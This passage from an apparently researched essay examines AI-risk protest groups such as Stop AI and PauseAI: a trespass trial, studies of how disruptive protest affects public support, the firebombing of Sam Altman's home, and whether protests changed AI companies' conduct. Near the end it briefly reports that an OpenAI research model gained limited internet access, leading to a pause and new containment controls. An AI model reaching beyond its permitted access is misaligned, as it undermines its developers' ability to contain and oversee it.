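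Hsiung also had better evidence of good faith than Stop AI. He carried a law professor's written opinion that rescuers should be able to plead necessity, and a former federal prosecutor had given him similar advice before the second trespass. Simpson warns in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that an opinion from a sympathetic lawyer who started with the conclusion would probably count against a defendant. Stop AI isn't known to have had any such opinion before it locked the doors. Its members will also find it harder to claim an honest mistake now that a jury has convicted one of them for the same conduct.

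Prosecutors can largely avoid the problem by charging protesters with refusing to leave private property instead. That charge carries up to six months in jail, Simpson notes, and the mistake defence doesn't apply to it.

The ruling may not last either. Roemer (2026), in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, reports that both sides asked the California Supreme Court to review it. The state attorney general's office also asked the court to depublish the opinion, which would stop lawyers from citing it as precedent. The office complained that the opinion makes "a defendant's own moral code a defense". That overstates the ruling, which requires a sincere belief about the law. But a jury may struggle to distinguish such a belief from a strong moral conviction, especially in an activist who holds both.

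### What did Kaufmyn's jury consider?

Begert's ruling on necessity has not been published, and reports of the trial leave it unclear whether he let the jury consider that defence. Stuart Russell testified as an expert for Kaufmyn, who said the verdict surprised her because of his testimony. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report, says the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. Her comment and the ynet report both suggest that jurors heard something about the danger.

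But they could have heard it without getting an instruction on necessity. The Hsiung ruling was less than six weeks old when the District Attorney announced the verdict, and it gave Begert a reason to admit evidence about Kaufmyn's beliefs on the business trespass charge alone. Kaufmyn had predicted a trial of about ten days if Begert allowed a necessity defense and a shorter one if he didn't. The trial seems to have been shorter, though her estimate was only a guess. Begert probably refused to allow the defense, because the planning and the lack of an imminent threat gave him strong legal grounds.

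Even a limited hearing for Russell's views would be more than the federal judge allowed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge excluded extinction scenarios from Russell's testimony, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. The danger of AI was less relevant there because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a nonprofit.

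### Publicity, disclosure and costs

Stop AI said the trial would be the first time in history that a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction. Hardly any reporters came. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that responded to the group's emailed press release by attending its press conference on the first morning. Kaufmyn partly blamed the low turnout on the court, which had given her only a few days' notice.

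Her seven days in jail brought the group much more publicity than the trial did. Outlets in Britain, Israel and the Arab world covered her jail term in August, and Democracy Now! broadcast her speaking from San Francisco County Jail before interviewing Connor Leahy of ControlAI about the existential threat from AI. The novelty of a "first" helped, and the next protester to go to jail won't have it.

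San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins also used the verdict to argue against the protesters' tactics, calling it a rejection of the idea "that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". An acquittal would have been far more useful to Stop AI, but the group chose a case it was likely to lose.

The trial produced no new information from OpenAI. Altman never testified, and the defence seems to have wanted him mainly to confirm warnings he had already made in public. Kaufmyn linked his testimony to the necessity defence, so without that defence the court had little reason to call him. The main benefit of the subpoena was probably the national news coverage it got because Altman was served on stage. Protesters who want internal documents can expect more from civil lawsuits, where each side can demand relevant records from the other. Musk's lawsuit had already made many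 of OpenAI's internal emails public.

But the case took more than 15 months from the February protest to the verdict, and the stay-away order keeps Kaufmyn from protesting at the front door of the company she most wants to stop. Others have been punished more harshly for comparable protests. Hsiung served about half of a 90-day sentence. Another California animal-rights activist, Zoe Rosenberg, was sentenced to 90 days after taking four chickens from a poultry plant, according to Fortune's *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025). Her convictions included felony conspiracy, which prosecutors could also consider charging when people plan a blockade together.

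Even an acquittal would not have left Stop AI free to keep blocking doors, though its founders had hoped it would. A jury's verdict doesn't bind other juries, and the police could still have removed the protesters the next time. OpenAI could also have sued for damages or asked a civil court for an injunction, an order to keep away that a judge can enforce with fines or jail.

OpenAI is not reported to have done either. It could hardly claim large losses from a blockade on a Saturday, and Stop AI's members have little money to pay damages. A lawsuit would also let the members demand OpenAI's records. But larger organisations have more to lose. In 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay more than $660 million over protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. A judge later cut the award roughly in half, but it was still large enough to threaten the group's American branch. A group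 like PauseAI, with staff and donors, would have good reason to avoid that risk even if it thought a criminal trial was worth having.

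## Whether disruption wins or loses public support

PauseAI forbids sit-ins partly because it expects them to put people off, while Stop AI expects blockades to win attention for the cause. Researchers have tested similar predictions on other movements, mostly climate and animal rights groups. Much of the apparent conflict between their results arises because they measure support for different things. A blockade can change what people think of the group staging it, of less disruptive groups with similar aims, or of the policy they all want, and these opinions don't always change together.

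### The group at the door

People tend to dislike disruptive protesters. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion groups, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants supported a movement less when its members used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property than when they protested more mildly. In five of the six experiments, participants who reacted badly to the tactics also became less favourable to the cause itself, largely regardless of their politics.

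In the last three experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, participants thought the extreme actions were immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the protesters. They then identified less with the movement and supported it less.

Two of the same researchers later worked with the sociologist Brent Simpson on an experiment that gives an idea of the size of the loss (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*). They described an animal rights group to about 1,100 people. Some read that it held marches and teach-ins, while others read that it blocked traffic and offices, poured blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Average support was 3.94 for the peaceful version and 2.99 for the radical one, a gap of about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of the peaceful version would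 be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the radical version about 64% of the time.

Stop AI's sit-ins are much milder than that, so they should lose less support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment on protests ranging from one at an office building to blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more support the group lost. Participants also became less willing to join the climate movement and less favourable to policies such as a carbon tax. A quiet blockade of an office would presumably be among the milder actions in this range, but it would probably still lose some support.

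### How a disliked group can help its allies

The radical flank effect is the rise or fall in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its more extreme ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term after studying donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). He concluded that the rise of more radical black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. It is hard to tell from donation records which came first, though. A group losing support to a moderate rival may turn to radical tactics to get noticed, in which case the moderates' success would have caused the radicalism.

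Experiments avoid this problem. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's participants read about the first group, and then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 among people who had first read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the rest. In a second experiment, which used climate groups and had about 1,650 participants, the averages were 73 and 69 out of 100. Those who had read about radical tactics were also slightly more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions.

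Moderate groups seem to gain by contrast, because a march looks tamer next to people throwing stones at cars, so readers find it easier to identify with the marchers. But the gain is small, at about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, which is like raising the chance in the random pairing above from 50% to 54%. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate group gained only about a quarter as much as the radical group lost.

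Overall, radical tactics helped the moderates and radical demands made little difference. But in both experiments, the moderates gained less when the radical group had extreme demands as well as extreme tactics. In the first, the gain fell from 0.42 points to 0.05. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban may reduce how much its disruptive tactics help more moderate groups.

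Social Change Lab looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil members spent a week climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. The researchers had YouGov survey a representative sample of the British public just before and just after the protests, and 1,415 people answered both times. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the results in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

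The share of people supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, which Social Change Lab equates to 1.75 million people. Most of that rise probably had causes other than greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. On the survey's scales, a one-point rise in awareness of Just Stop Oil went with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would explain an increase in support of about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06 points the survey recorded.

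Even that third is uncertain, because the COP27 climate summit overlapped with the protests. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have become more supportive of environmental charities anyway. Social Change Lab replies that if climate news in general were responsible, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it didn't. This is a fairly good answer, but it doesn't rule out every explanation of this kind. The first survey also named both groups, which may have prompted people to compare them.

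Other researchers have found weaker evidence for the effect. The experiment with the office building found no gain for a moderate climate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments in which participants read fake newspaper articles. In the first, 485 people read about a British campaign over sustainable university catering, and a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about an American anti-fracking movement, and a radical flank only reduced support for the radicals. The effect is probably real, but too small for a movement to rely on.

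### Attention and the cause

Defenders of disruption point out that people can dislike a group's methods and still agree with its cause. If that is the usual reaction, a group can be unpopular without hurting its cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies that support this view, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a rally with placards or a blockade with spray paint. Reading about the blockade turned them against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

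But a study of that size can easily miss a small loss of support. If the true effect were 0.14 standard deviations, the same size as the gain for moderates above, a study of 511 people split into two groups would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

| Study | Design | The disruptive group | Moderate groups | The cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Six experiments, 3,399 people | Less support | – | Less support in five of the six |
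| Simpson and colleagues | Two experiments, 2,772 people | Less support | Slightly more support | No change found |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Surveys before and after a real protest, 1,415 people | – | More support among people whose awareness rose | No clear link |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Experiment | Less support | No gain found | Less support |
| Anthropocene Magazine | Two studies, 689 people | More negative views | – | No loss found |
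| Dasch and colleagues | Two experiments, 940 people | Less support in the second | More support in the first | – |

In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden, a co-author of the M25 study, objects that researchers in these experiments make sure everyone reads about the protest, while in real life far more people hear about a blockade than about a rally. For example, a rally that won over 2% of 10,000 readers would gain 200 supporters, while a blockade that won over only 0.5% of 100,000 readers would gain 500.

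The argument depends on the blockade winning over more readers than it loses. If it drives away 0.5% of them instead, the same publicity loses the cause 500 supporters. Vandeweerdt and a collaborator tested which is more realistic in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. They collected every mainstream British news article on disruptive environmental protests over two years, drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards those with more readers, and showed them to British adults. The preliminary results were mixed but mainly positive. Real articles often explain what the protesters want, which may be why they do less damage than a researcher's short description of a blocked road.

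Publicity can also make an issue seem more urgent without changing anyone's opinion on it. Insulate Britain blocked major roads from 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, and the public disliked its tactics. Social Change Lab credits the group with greatly raising the profile of insulation, which more moderate organisations then used to get policy changes, according to Transformer. Insulate Britain itself said it had failed. (Energy prices were also soaring in Britain at the time, which would have made people think about insulation without any roadblocks.)

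Some backlashes fade too. Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, a famous British horse race, in 2023. The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* reports that Social Change Lab found an initial backlash but no sign of lasting harm to the cause. Surveys taken the day after a blockade may therefore overstate the harm it does.

### When radicals drag moderates down

Moderate groups benefit from the contrast with radicals only if people can tell the two apart. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps turn into harm, if opponents convince the public that the two are one group or close allies. They also acknowledge that their experiments favoured a positive result, because participants read about both groups within minutes. Someone who hears about a blockade in November and a march in March may not remember that different groups organised them.

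PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) notes their similar names and covers the attention both received after an attack on Sam Altman's home, although the suspect belonged to neither. Members of both also joined the November march for a treaty between the United States and China. Stop AI's members blocked Anthropic's doors while Ban RSI held a lawful rally outside, and onlookers would have struggled to tell who belonged to which group.

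A moderate group can reduce the confusion by saying clearly, as PauseAI does, that it doesn't take part in lawbreaking. Simpson and colleagues think this might even increase the benefit the group gets from the radicals.

Violence is the other factor likely to turn the effect negative. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can draw attention to an issue so that "all boats rise", but that violence can leave a whole movement "tarnished". The experiments provide little evidence of this damage. In the second one by Simpson and colleagues, the moderates still gained support when the radicals threw stones and bottles at the cars of oil company employees. But the participants were reading about an invented group, without the news coverage of victims or political calls for a crackdown that real violence can bring.

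The best evidence on violence comes from the civil rights era. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) compared how American counties voted for president between 1964 and 1972, depending on whether there had been a black-led protest within 100 miles in the previous two years. He concentrated on counties that were at least 90% white, so that the results would mostly reflect white voters. He counted a protest as violent if at least 30 people took part and it caused noticeable injuries or property damage. The Democrats, by then the party of civil rights, gained about 1.6 percentage points after nearby nonviolent protests and lost between 2.2 and 5.4 points after violent ones.

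Counties near violent protests might have been turning against the Democrats anyway. To test whether the protests were the cause, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when 137 violent protests followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. Rain keeps people off the streets, but a wet week in April has no obvious effect on how a county votes in November. So if drier counties moved further towards the Republicans, the protests were probably the reason. Using this method, he estimated that the Democrats lost between 5.6 and 7.9 points because of the protests. Rain before the assassination, or after most of the protests had ended, made no detectable difference, as one would expect if the protests caused the shift.

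The size of the loss is less certain, since a direct comparison of the same counties puts it at under two points. Wasow used a figure close to the lower estimate when he simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

Wasow thinks newspapers caused much of the difference. They wrote about rights when protesters were peaceful and about riots when protesters were violent, and they gave peaceful protesters the most attention when the police attacked them. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to respond violently.

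This result supports nonviolence but doesn't settle the dispute between PauseAI and Stop AI, because Wasow did not separate lawful marches from sit-ins. Stop AI also can't count on harsh policing to win it sympathy, because San Francisco police have been fairly restrained with its members. Ryan Enos, a political scientist quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying the results directly to the present, because the 1960s riots were far more destructive than modern ones and took place near the height of racial tension in twentieth-century America.

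### How much of this applies to AI?

There seem to be no published experiments on how people react to disruptive protests against AI, though researchers have tested which arguments move people. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which asked for funding for such tests, warned that campaigners were working without evidence about which strategies were effective.

Two tests were discouraging for groups that talk mainly about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a newcomer to AI safety, describes a March 2026 test in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for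 AI regulation. In an earlier test with 1,063 people, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction also ranked last, and jobs and children ranked first.

The essay cites behaviour that fits the same pattern. PauseAI's London march drew about 300 people, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair, since signing a petition takes a minute and the data centre would have been nearby. But the experiments do suggest that a blockade about extinction combines a tactic people dislike with the message least likely to make them act. Stop AI might do better by campaigning on autonomous weapons. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab also found these to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

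The climate results depend on publicity that AI protesters don't have. In the M25 survey, 92% of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. If one person in ten had heard of Stop AI and, independently, one in ten had heard of PauseAI, only one in a hundred would know both and could compare them. Social Change Lab itself says the radical flank effect may work best in large movements, where the public can more easily tell the factions apart. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes civil society's response to AI as small and divided between people worried about present harms and those worried about extinction.

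Party politics has mattered less for AI so far. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue, though people knew little about it and were pessimistic about jobs. This could protect AI protesters from one kind of backlash. The M25 survey showed signs that Just Stop Oil made people who were already cool towards environmental groups less supportive of climate policies, and made sympathisers more supportive. Fewer people are firmly hostile to AI safety, so a blockade would provoke fewer opponents.

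But barely formed opinions are also easier to change. People who first encounter the subject through a protest that locks an office door may take the concern less seriously, or start to see it as partisan. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that his movement had to avoid this "at all costs".

Experts on protest think disruption works much better for causes the public already supports. In Social Change Lab's *Expert survey on social movements and protest*, 69% thought disruption is effective for causes with high awareness and high support, such as climate change. Only 30% thought so for well-known causes with little support, such as opposition to vaccines. Rules for AI companies are popular, so a blockade to demand safety testing would be closer to the climate case. Public support for a permanent ban on AGI is much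 less clear.

For now, a small blockade probably has almost no effect on national opinion, because so few people hear about it. The risk of losing support would grow with publicity. Researchers could find out more fairly cheaply by showing people a news report of either the rally or the blockade at Anthropic and then asking what they think of Stop AI, PauseAI and a moratorium. They would need about 1,600 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for moderate climate groups.

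### Kirchner's disappearance and the attacks in April 2026

According to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner in November 2025 after he assaulted another member, who then feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against people who work at AI companies.

Kirchner posted before dawn on 21 November that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices later that day. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes WIRED's report that he had allegedly expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". A member of OpenAI's security team told staff that there was no sign of an active threat at that point. Kirchner was still missing the following June. Nobody has shown that he planned an attack, and his intentions are unknown.

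At about 4 am on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police say, the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters three miles away. They arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, less than two hours after the attack, according to The Guardian's *How a fiery attack on Sam Altman's home unfolded*. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, among other offences, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

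Two days later, a gunshot was reportedly fired from a car passing Altman's home. PinkNews' *Anti-AI activist charged with firebombing OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) treats this as a separate incident and gives no motive, so it shouldn't count as evidence about AI protesters.

PauseAI and Stop AI quickly condemned the firebombing and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI wished "safety and peace to Sam Altman, his family, and everyone affected", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI-risk campaign group Future of Life Institute, also responded quickly, saying that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate.

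PauseAI also disclosed that the suspect had joined its Discord forum about two years before the attack. None of his 34 messages there explicitly called for violence, but one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Transformer reported that his username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. It would have been easy to take the name as a joke, as it probably is for most people who choose one like it.

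No published poll seems to have measured how the attack affected support for the movement. PauseAI held its largest rally seven months later, so the attack didn't stop the group from growing, though the rally might have been larger without it.

### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

Critics say the firebombing was a predictable result of telling people they are about to die. Most people accept that force can be justified against a killer when nothing else will stop him. Someone who hears that an AI company will probably kill everyone within a few years, and that governments won't act, might apply the same reasoning to its chief executive. Techdirt argued against "doomer" rhetoric after Kirchner's disappearance, and in April Transformer suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable consequence of how a technical community focused on extinction had raised the alarm.

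The court documents partly support the critics. Moreno-Gama wrote about AI's supposed risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint quoted in CP24's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Prosecutors also say his writings threatened other technology leaders and included their addresses. If the documents are accurate, he chose his target because he feared extinction.

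They don't establish where he got the fear or whether he would have been violent without it. He could have picked it up from a book, a podcast or an interview with an AI executive, or he could have been angry before he found a cause. Claims that PauseAI's forum radicalised him, or that it played no part, are conjecture.

It's also hard to infer much from the rarity of such attacks. If 100 million people heard the warning and it led one in 50 million of them to violence, it would cause two attacks, even though almost everyone who heard it stayed peaceful. So campaigners can't clear themselves of blame by pointing to their peaceful supporters, and critics can't conclude from the attacks that worried people in general are dangerous.

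A small risk of violence would not by itself be enough reason to stop warning people about extinction from AI. Anthropic and Altman have given similar warnings, so a rule against mentioning extinction would stop the companies from giving them too, and it would leave the public less able to judge a danger that may be real.

Campaigners have more choice about how they describe the people involved. They can warn that a technology could kill everyone without blaming a company's staff, whom Guido Reichstadter called part of a "malignant conspiracy". Very confident predictions make such blame worse, because someone who is 99% sure of extinction within three years has little reason to wait for an election. Groups could drop both the accusations and the overconfidence without weakening any claim they have good evidence for.

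Protest organisers can reply that open, nonviolent groups make violence less likely. Such groups give frightened people something to do besides brood, such as marching, lobbying or sitting in a doorway, and introduce them to others who may notice if they start to talk about hurting someone. On this view, the most dangerous person is one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and has nobody to discuss it with.

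The two cases only partly support this reply. Kirchner had an outlet in one of the movement's most confrontational nonviolent groups, and according to its members he renounced nonviolence anyway. But the people around him heard what he said and warned the police within days, much sooner than a stranger could have. Moreno-Gama could have joined PauseAI's protests but apparently only posted on its forum, where moderators had little information about him.

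## Whether the protests changed what companies and governments do

Protesters want public support mainly because they hope it will change what companies and governments do. Since 2023, companies and governments have done several things that protesters asked for, or something close. It's much harder to say why, because security incidents, newspaper stories, worried employees and new laws also gave them reasons to act, often in the same months.

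### What makes a company give in?

Companies don't answer to voters, so protesters need other ways to pressure them, such as threatening their sales, share price, reputation or ability to keep staff. Brayden King, who studies social movements and business at Northwestern University, has tested several of these.

In a 2007 study, King and the sociologist Sarah Soule looked at 342 protests against American companies that *The New York Times* had reported between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price with the price they would have expected from its past performance and the wider market. From 20 days before a protest to five days after it, the shares did about 1% worse than expected. When King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other company news, such as layoffs or an earnings report, the gap fell to 0.4%. Most of that period comes before the protest, so some of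 the loss may be investors' reaction to whatever the protesters were angry about.

Protests over labour or consumer issues did the most damage. The number of protesters made no clear difference, but each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further loss of about 0.1%. Companies that the newspaper had covered often in the previous year lost less, presumably because investors had already formed a view of them.

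On this evidence, investors in AI companies have little reason to react to a protest about extinction. Such a protest isn't a dispute with workers or customers, and reporters already write about these companies constantly. Anthropic had also already warned its investors in its prospectus.

Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and attention mattered more if their reputation had recently declined. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) drew on earlier studies to estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Boycotts by small groups are likely to succeed less often, since most never reach a national newspaper.

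The concessions also tend not to change a company's main business. In one of King's cases, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition said reinforced racial stereotypes, and announced a 35% increase in its budget for minority spending. Neither concession required Toyota to stop making cars, whereas a pause would stop an AI company from doing the work its investors fund.

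In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King said that boycotts rarely hurt sales and mostly work by producing bad press. He also wondered whether companies now face so many boycotts that they might do better to "wait it out". According to the Kellogg School of Management, he thinks the civil rights boycotts were different because they cut directly into profits. During the 1960 sit-ins in Greensboro, North Carolina, a Woolworth's manager reported that the protests had cost the store about $200,000, and the store eventually agreed to integrate. OpenAI sells over the internet, so a sit-in in its doorway doesn't stop customers from buying.

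### Modified crops and military contracts

European campaigners against genetically modified crops won an unofficial moratorium on approving new modified crops that lasted from 1999 to 2002, according to the 2023 study that compares them with AI protesters. The study found no marches of tens of thousands of people behind the moratorium.

Campaigners against genetically modified food put pressure on shops and governments at the same time. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets about supermarkets that sold it. The British chain Iceland dropped it in March 1998, and the other large chains had followed by spring 1999. Several countries had also banned modified crops that the European Union had approved, with help from Green parties in government. Companies then faced different rules in different countries and came to want common European rules, but the strictest governments could block looser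 ones.

The campaigners were also lucky that mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep, though unrelated to modified crops, drew hostile press coverage to the whole subject. In Britain, opposition to modified crops rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999.

AI protesters have a harder job than campaigners against genetically modified food did. Shoppers gave up very little by choosing ordinary tomatoes, but many people would miss ChatGPT. A European government could also keep modified crops out of its fields, but it can't stop OpenAI from training a model in Texas. The study's author, who had taken part in AI protests, also thought a drop in sales was a weak threat because OpenAI was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and carrying on regardless.

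That reason is weaker now. By the end of February 2026, OpenAI was taking in money at a rate of $25 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, and Anthropic has since gained public shareholders.

Customers had a chance to use this power in March 2026, after OpenAI took Anthropic's place as the Pentagon's main AI supplier. Posts about quitting ChatGPT spread on Reddit, and about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters. OpenAI reportedly went back to the Pentagon to negotiate more safeguards, because its first attempt had failed to reassure the public. The anger online probably did more than the small protest, and OpenAI's own staff may have mattered more than either. In a leaked memo, Dario Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees". (He runs a rival company, and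 he later apologised for the memo's tone.)

Many of the protesters told Platformer they had recently left ChatGPT, one of them for Google's Gemini, and several already preferred Claude. A boycott like this gives each company a reason to behave better than its rivals, but it hardly reduces the money going into AI.

Companies find skilled employees harder to replace than customers. In 2018 about 3,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Within a few months Google said it would not renew the contract. But those employees wanted Google to drop one project, whereas an employee who campaigns for a pause is asking colleagues to stop much of their work.

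### Google DeepMind and the government's testers

PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind is the best case to examine because its demands were specific and Google later did some of what it asked. The group protested on 30 June 2025 about the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 29 August its British chapter, PauseAI UK, repeated the protest's three demands in an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. Of the 63 politicians who signed, 14 sat in the House of Commons and the rest in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

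The letter quickly led Google to disclose new information. Google told TIME, for an article about the letter, that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and with three private testers, which it named. It also admitted that the institute had received the model only after its public release, which was a worse lapse than the letter had alleged.

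Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November.

| PauseAI's demand | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count a model as deployed once the public can use it | Google called the model experimental and published no safety report at release | Google called the model a preview but published safety results at release |
| Publish a timetable for reports on all future models | No timetable | No known timetable |
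| Name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests | No names until August, and no dates | Some names, including the institute, but no dates |

In the announcement *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) said that Google had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" and to Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, the three private testers it had named in August. Google's technical report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), refers only to "third party evaluator(s)" in its accounts of chemical, biological and nuclear testing. One comment on the blog thezvi credited Google with publishing on time but called the lack of detail about outside testing disappointing.

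Miller, of PauseAI's British chapter, points out that the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter, implying that the letter had something to do with it. Google's public account mentions neither the letter nor the protest. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The institute also described two years of collaboration in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. If early access was already normal, Google was returning to its usual practice, but that doesn't explain why the institute got Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

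Google had reasons to improve other than PauseAI's protest. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) accused it of breaking its promises. Google published its first model card a week later and a longer version on 28 April, two months before the protest. So it was already responding to criticism, or at least catching up, without pressure from protesters.

European law is another possible cause. New duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and Google had signed the accompanying code of practice, which provides for outside testing and safety reports to regulators. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro uses the European rules' term "systemic risk". The wider partnership with the British government that Google DeepMind announced in December may also have contributed, since a company negotiating such a deal has good reason to be generous to the government's testers.

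It would help to know whether companies that PauseAI did not target changed as much as Google did. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the government whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, but the minister declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The letter probably deserves some of the credit, but not most of it. Suppose, for illustration, that Google had a 70% chance of giving the institute early access without the letter and an 85% chance with it. Since Google did give access, the chance that the letter made the difference would be 15 out of 85, or about one in six. The June protest deserves even less credit, because Google is not known to have changed anything between the protest and the letter. The protest may have helped by keeping volunteers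 involved long enough to email their MPs.

### Chief executives, pauses and resignations

No chief executive of a leading AI company seems to have made the full promise that Stop the AI Race asked for. Anthropic and Hassabis have come closest, with statements about what they would probably do. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis went further in July 2026, proposing an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Such a body could set the date for a pause, which the chief executives' promises leave open. Hassabis published the plan three days after a San Francisco march whose route included Google, but he had presumably started work on it before the march.

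OpenAI has paused some of its work even though its rivals had not stopped, which is more than the marchers asked of it. Axios reported that in August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes that incident.

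There is no good evidence that protesters caused either pause. The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the security failures are enough to explain both pauses. About two dozen people protested outside the Dreamforce conference three days before the September pause began, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it. When OpenAI resumed, it had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes make it harder for a model to escape, but they don't commit OpenAI to building weaker models.

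Protesters have also tried to persuade staff to leave. Outside OpenAI in March, they chanted "Quit your job!" while people who were probably employees walked past and avoided eye contact. No employee is known to have resigned because of a protest, though someone might resign months later without saying why.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", and joined the rally outside its headquarters two months later, KQED reported. Because he resigned before the rally, his case is better evidence that resignations help protests than that protests cause resignations. A former researcher can speak about a company with an authority that most marchers lack.

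### Parliament, the White House and Congress

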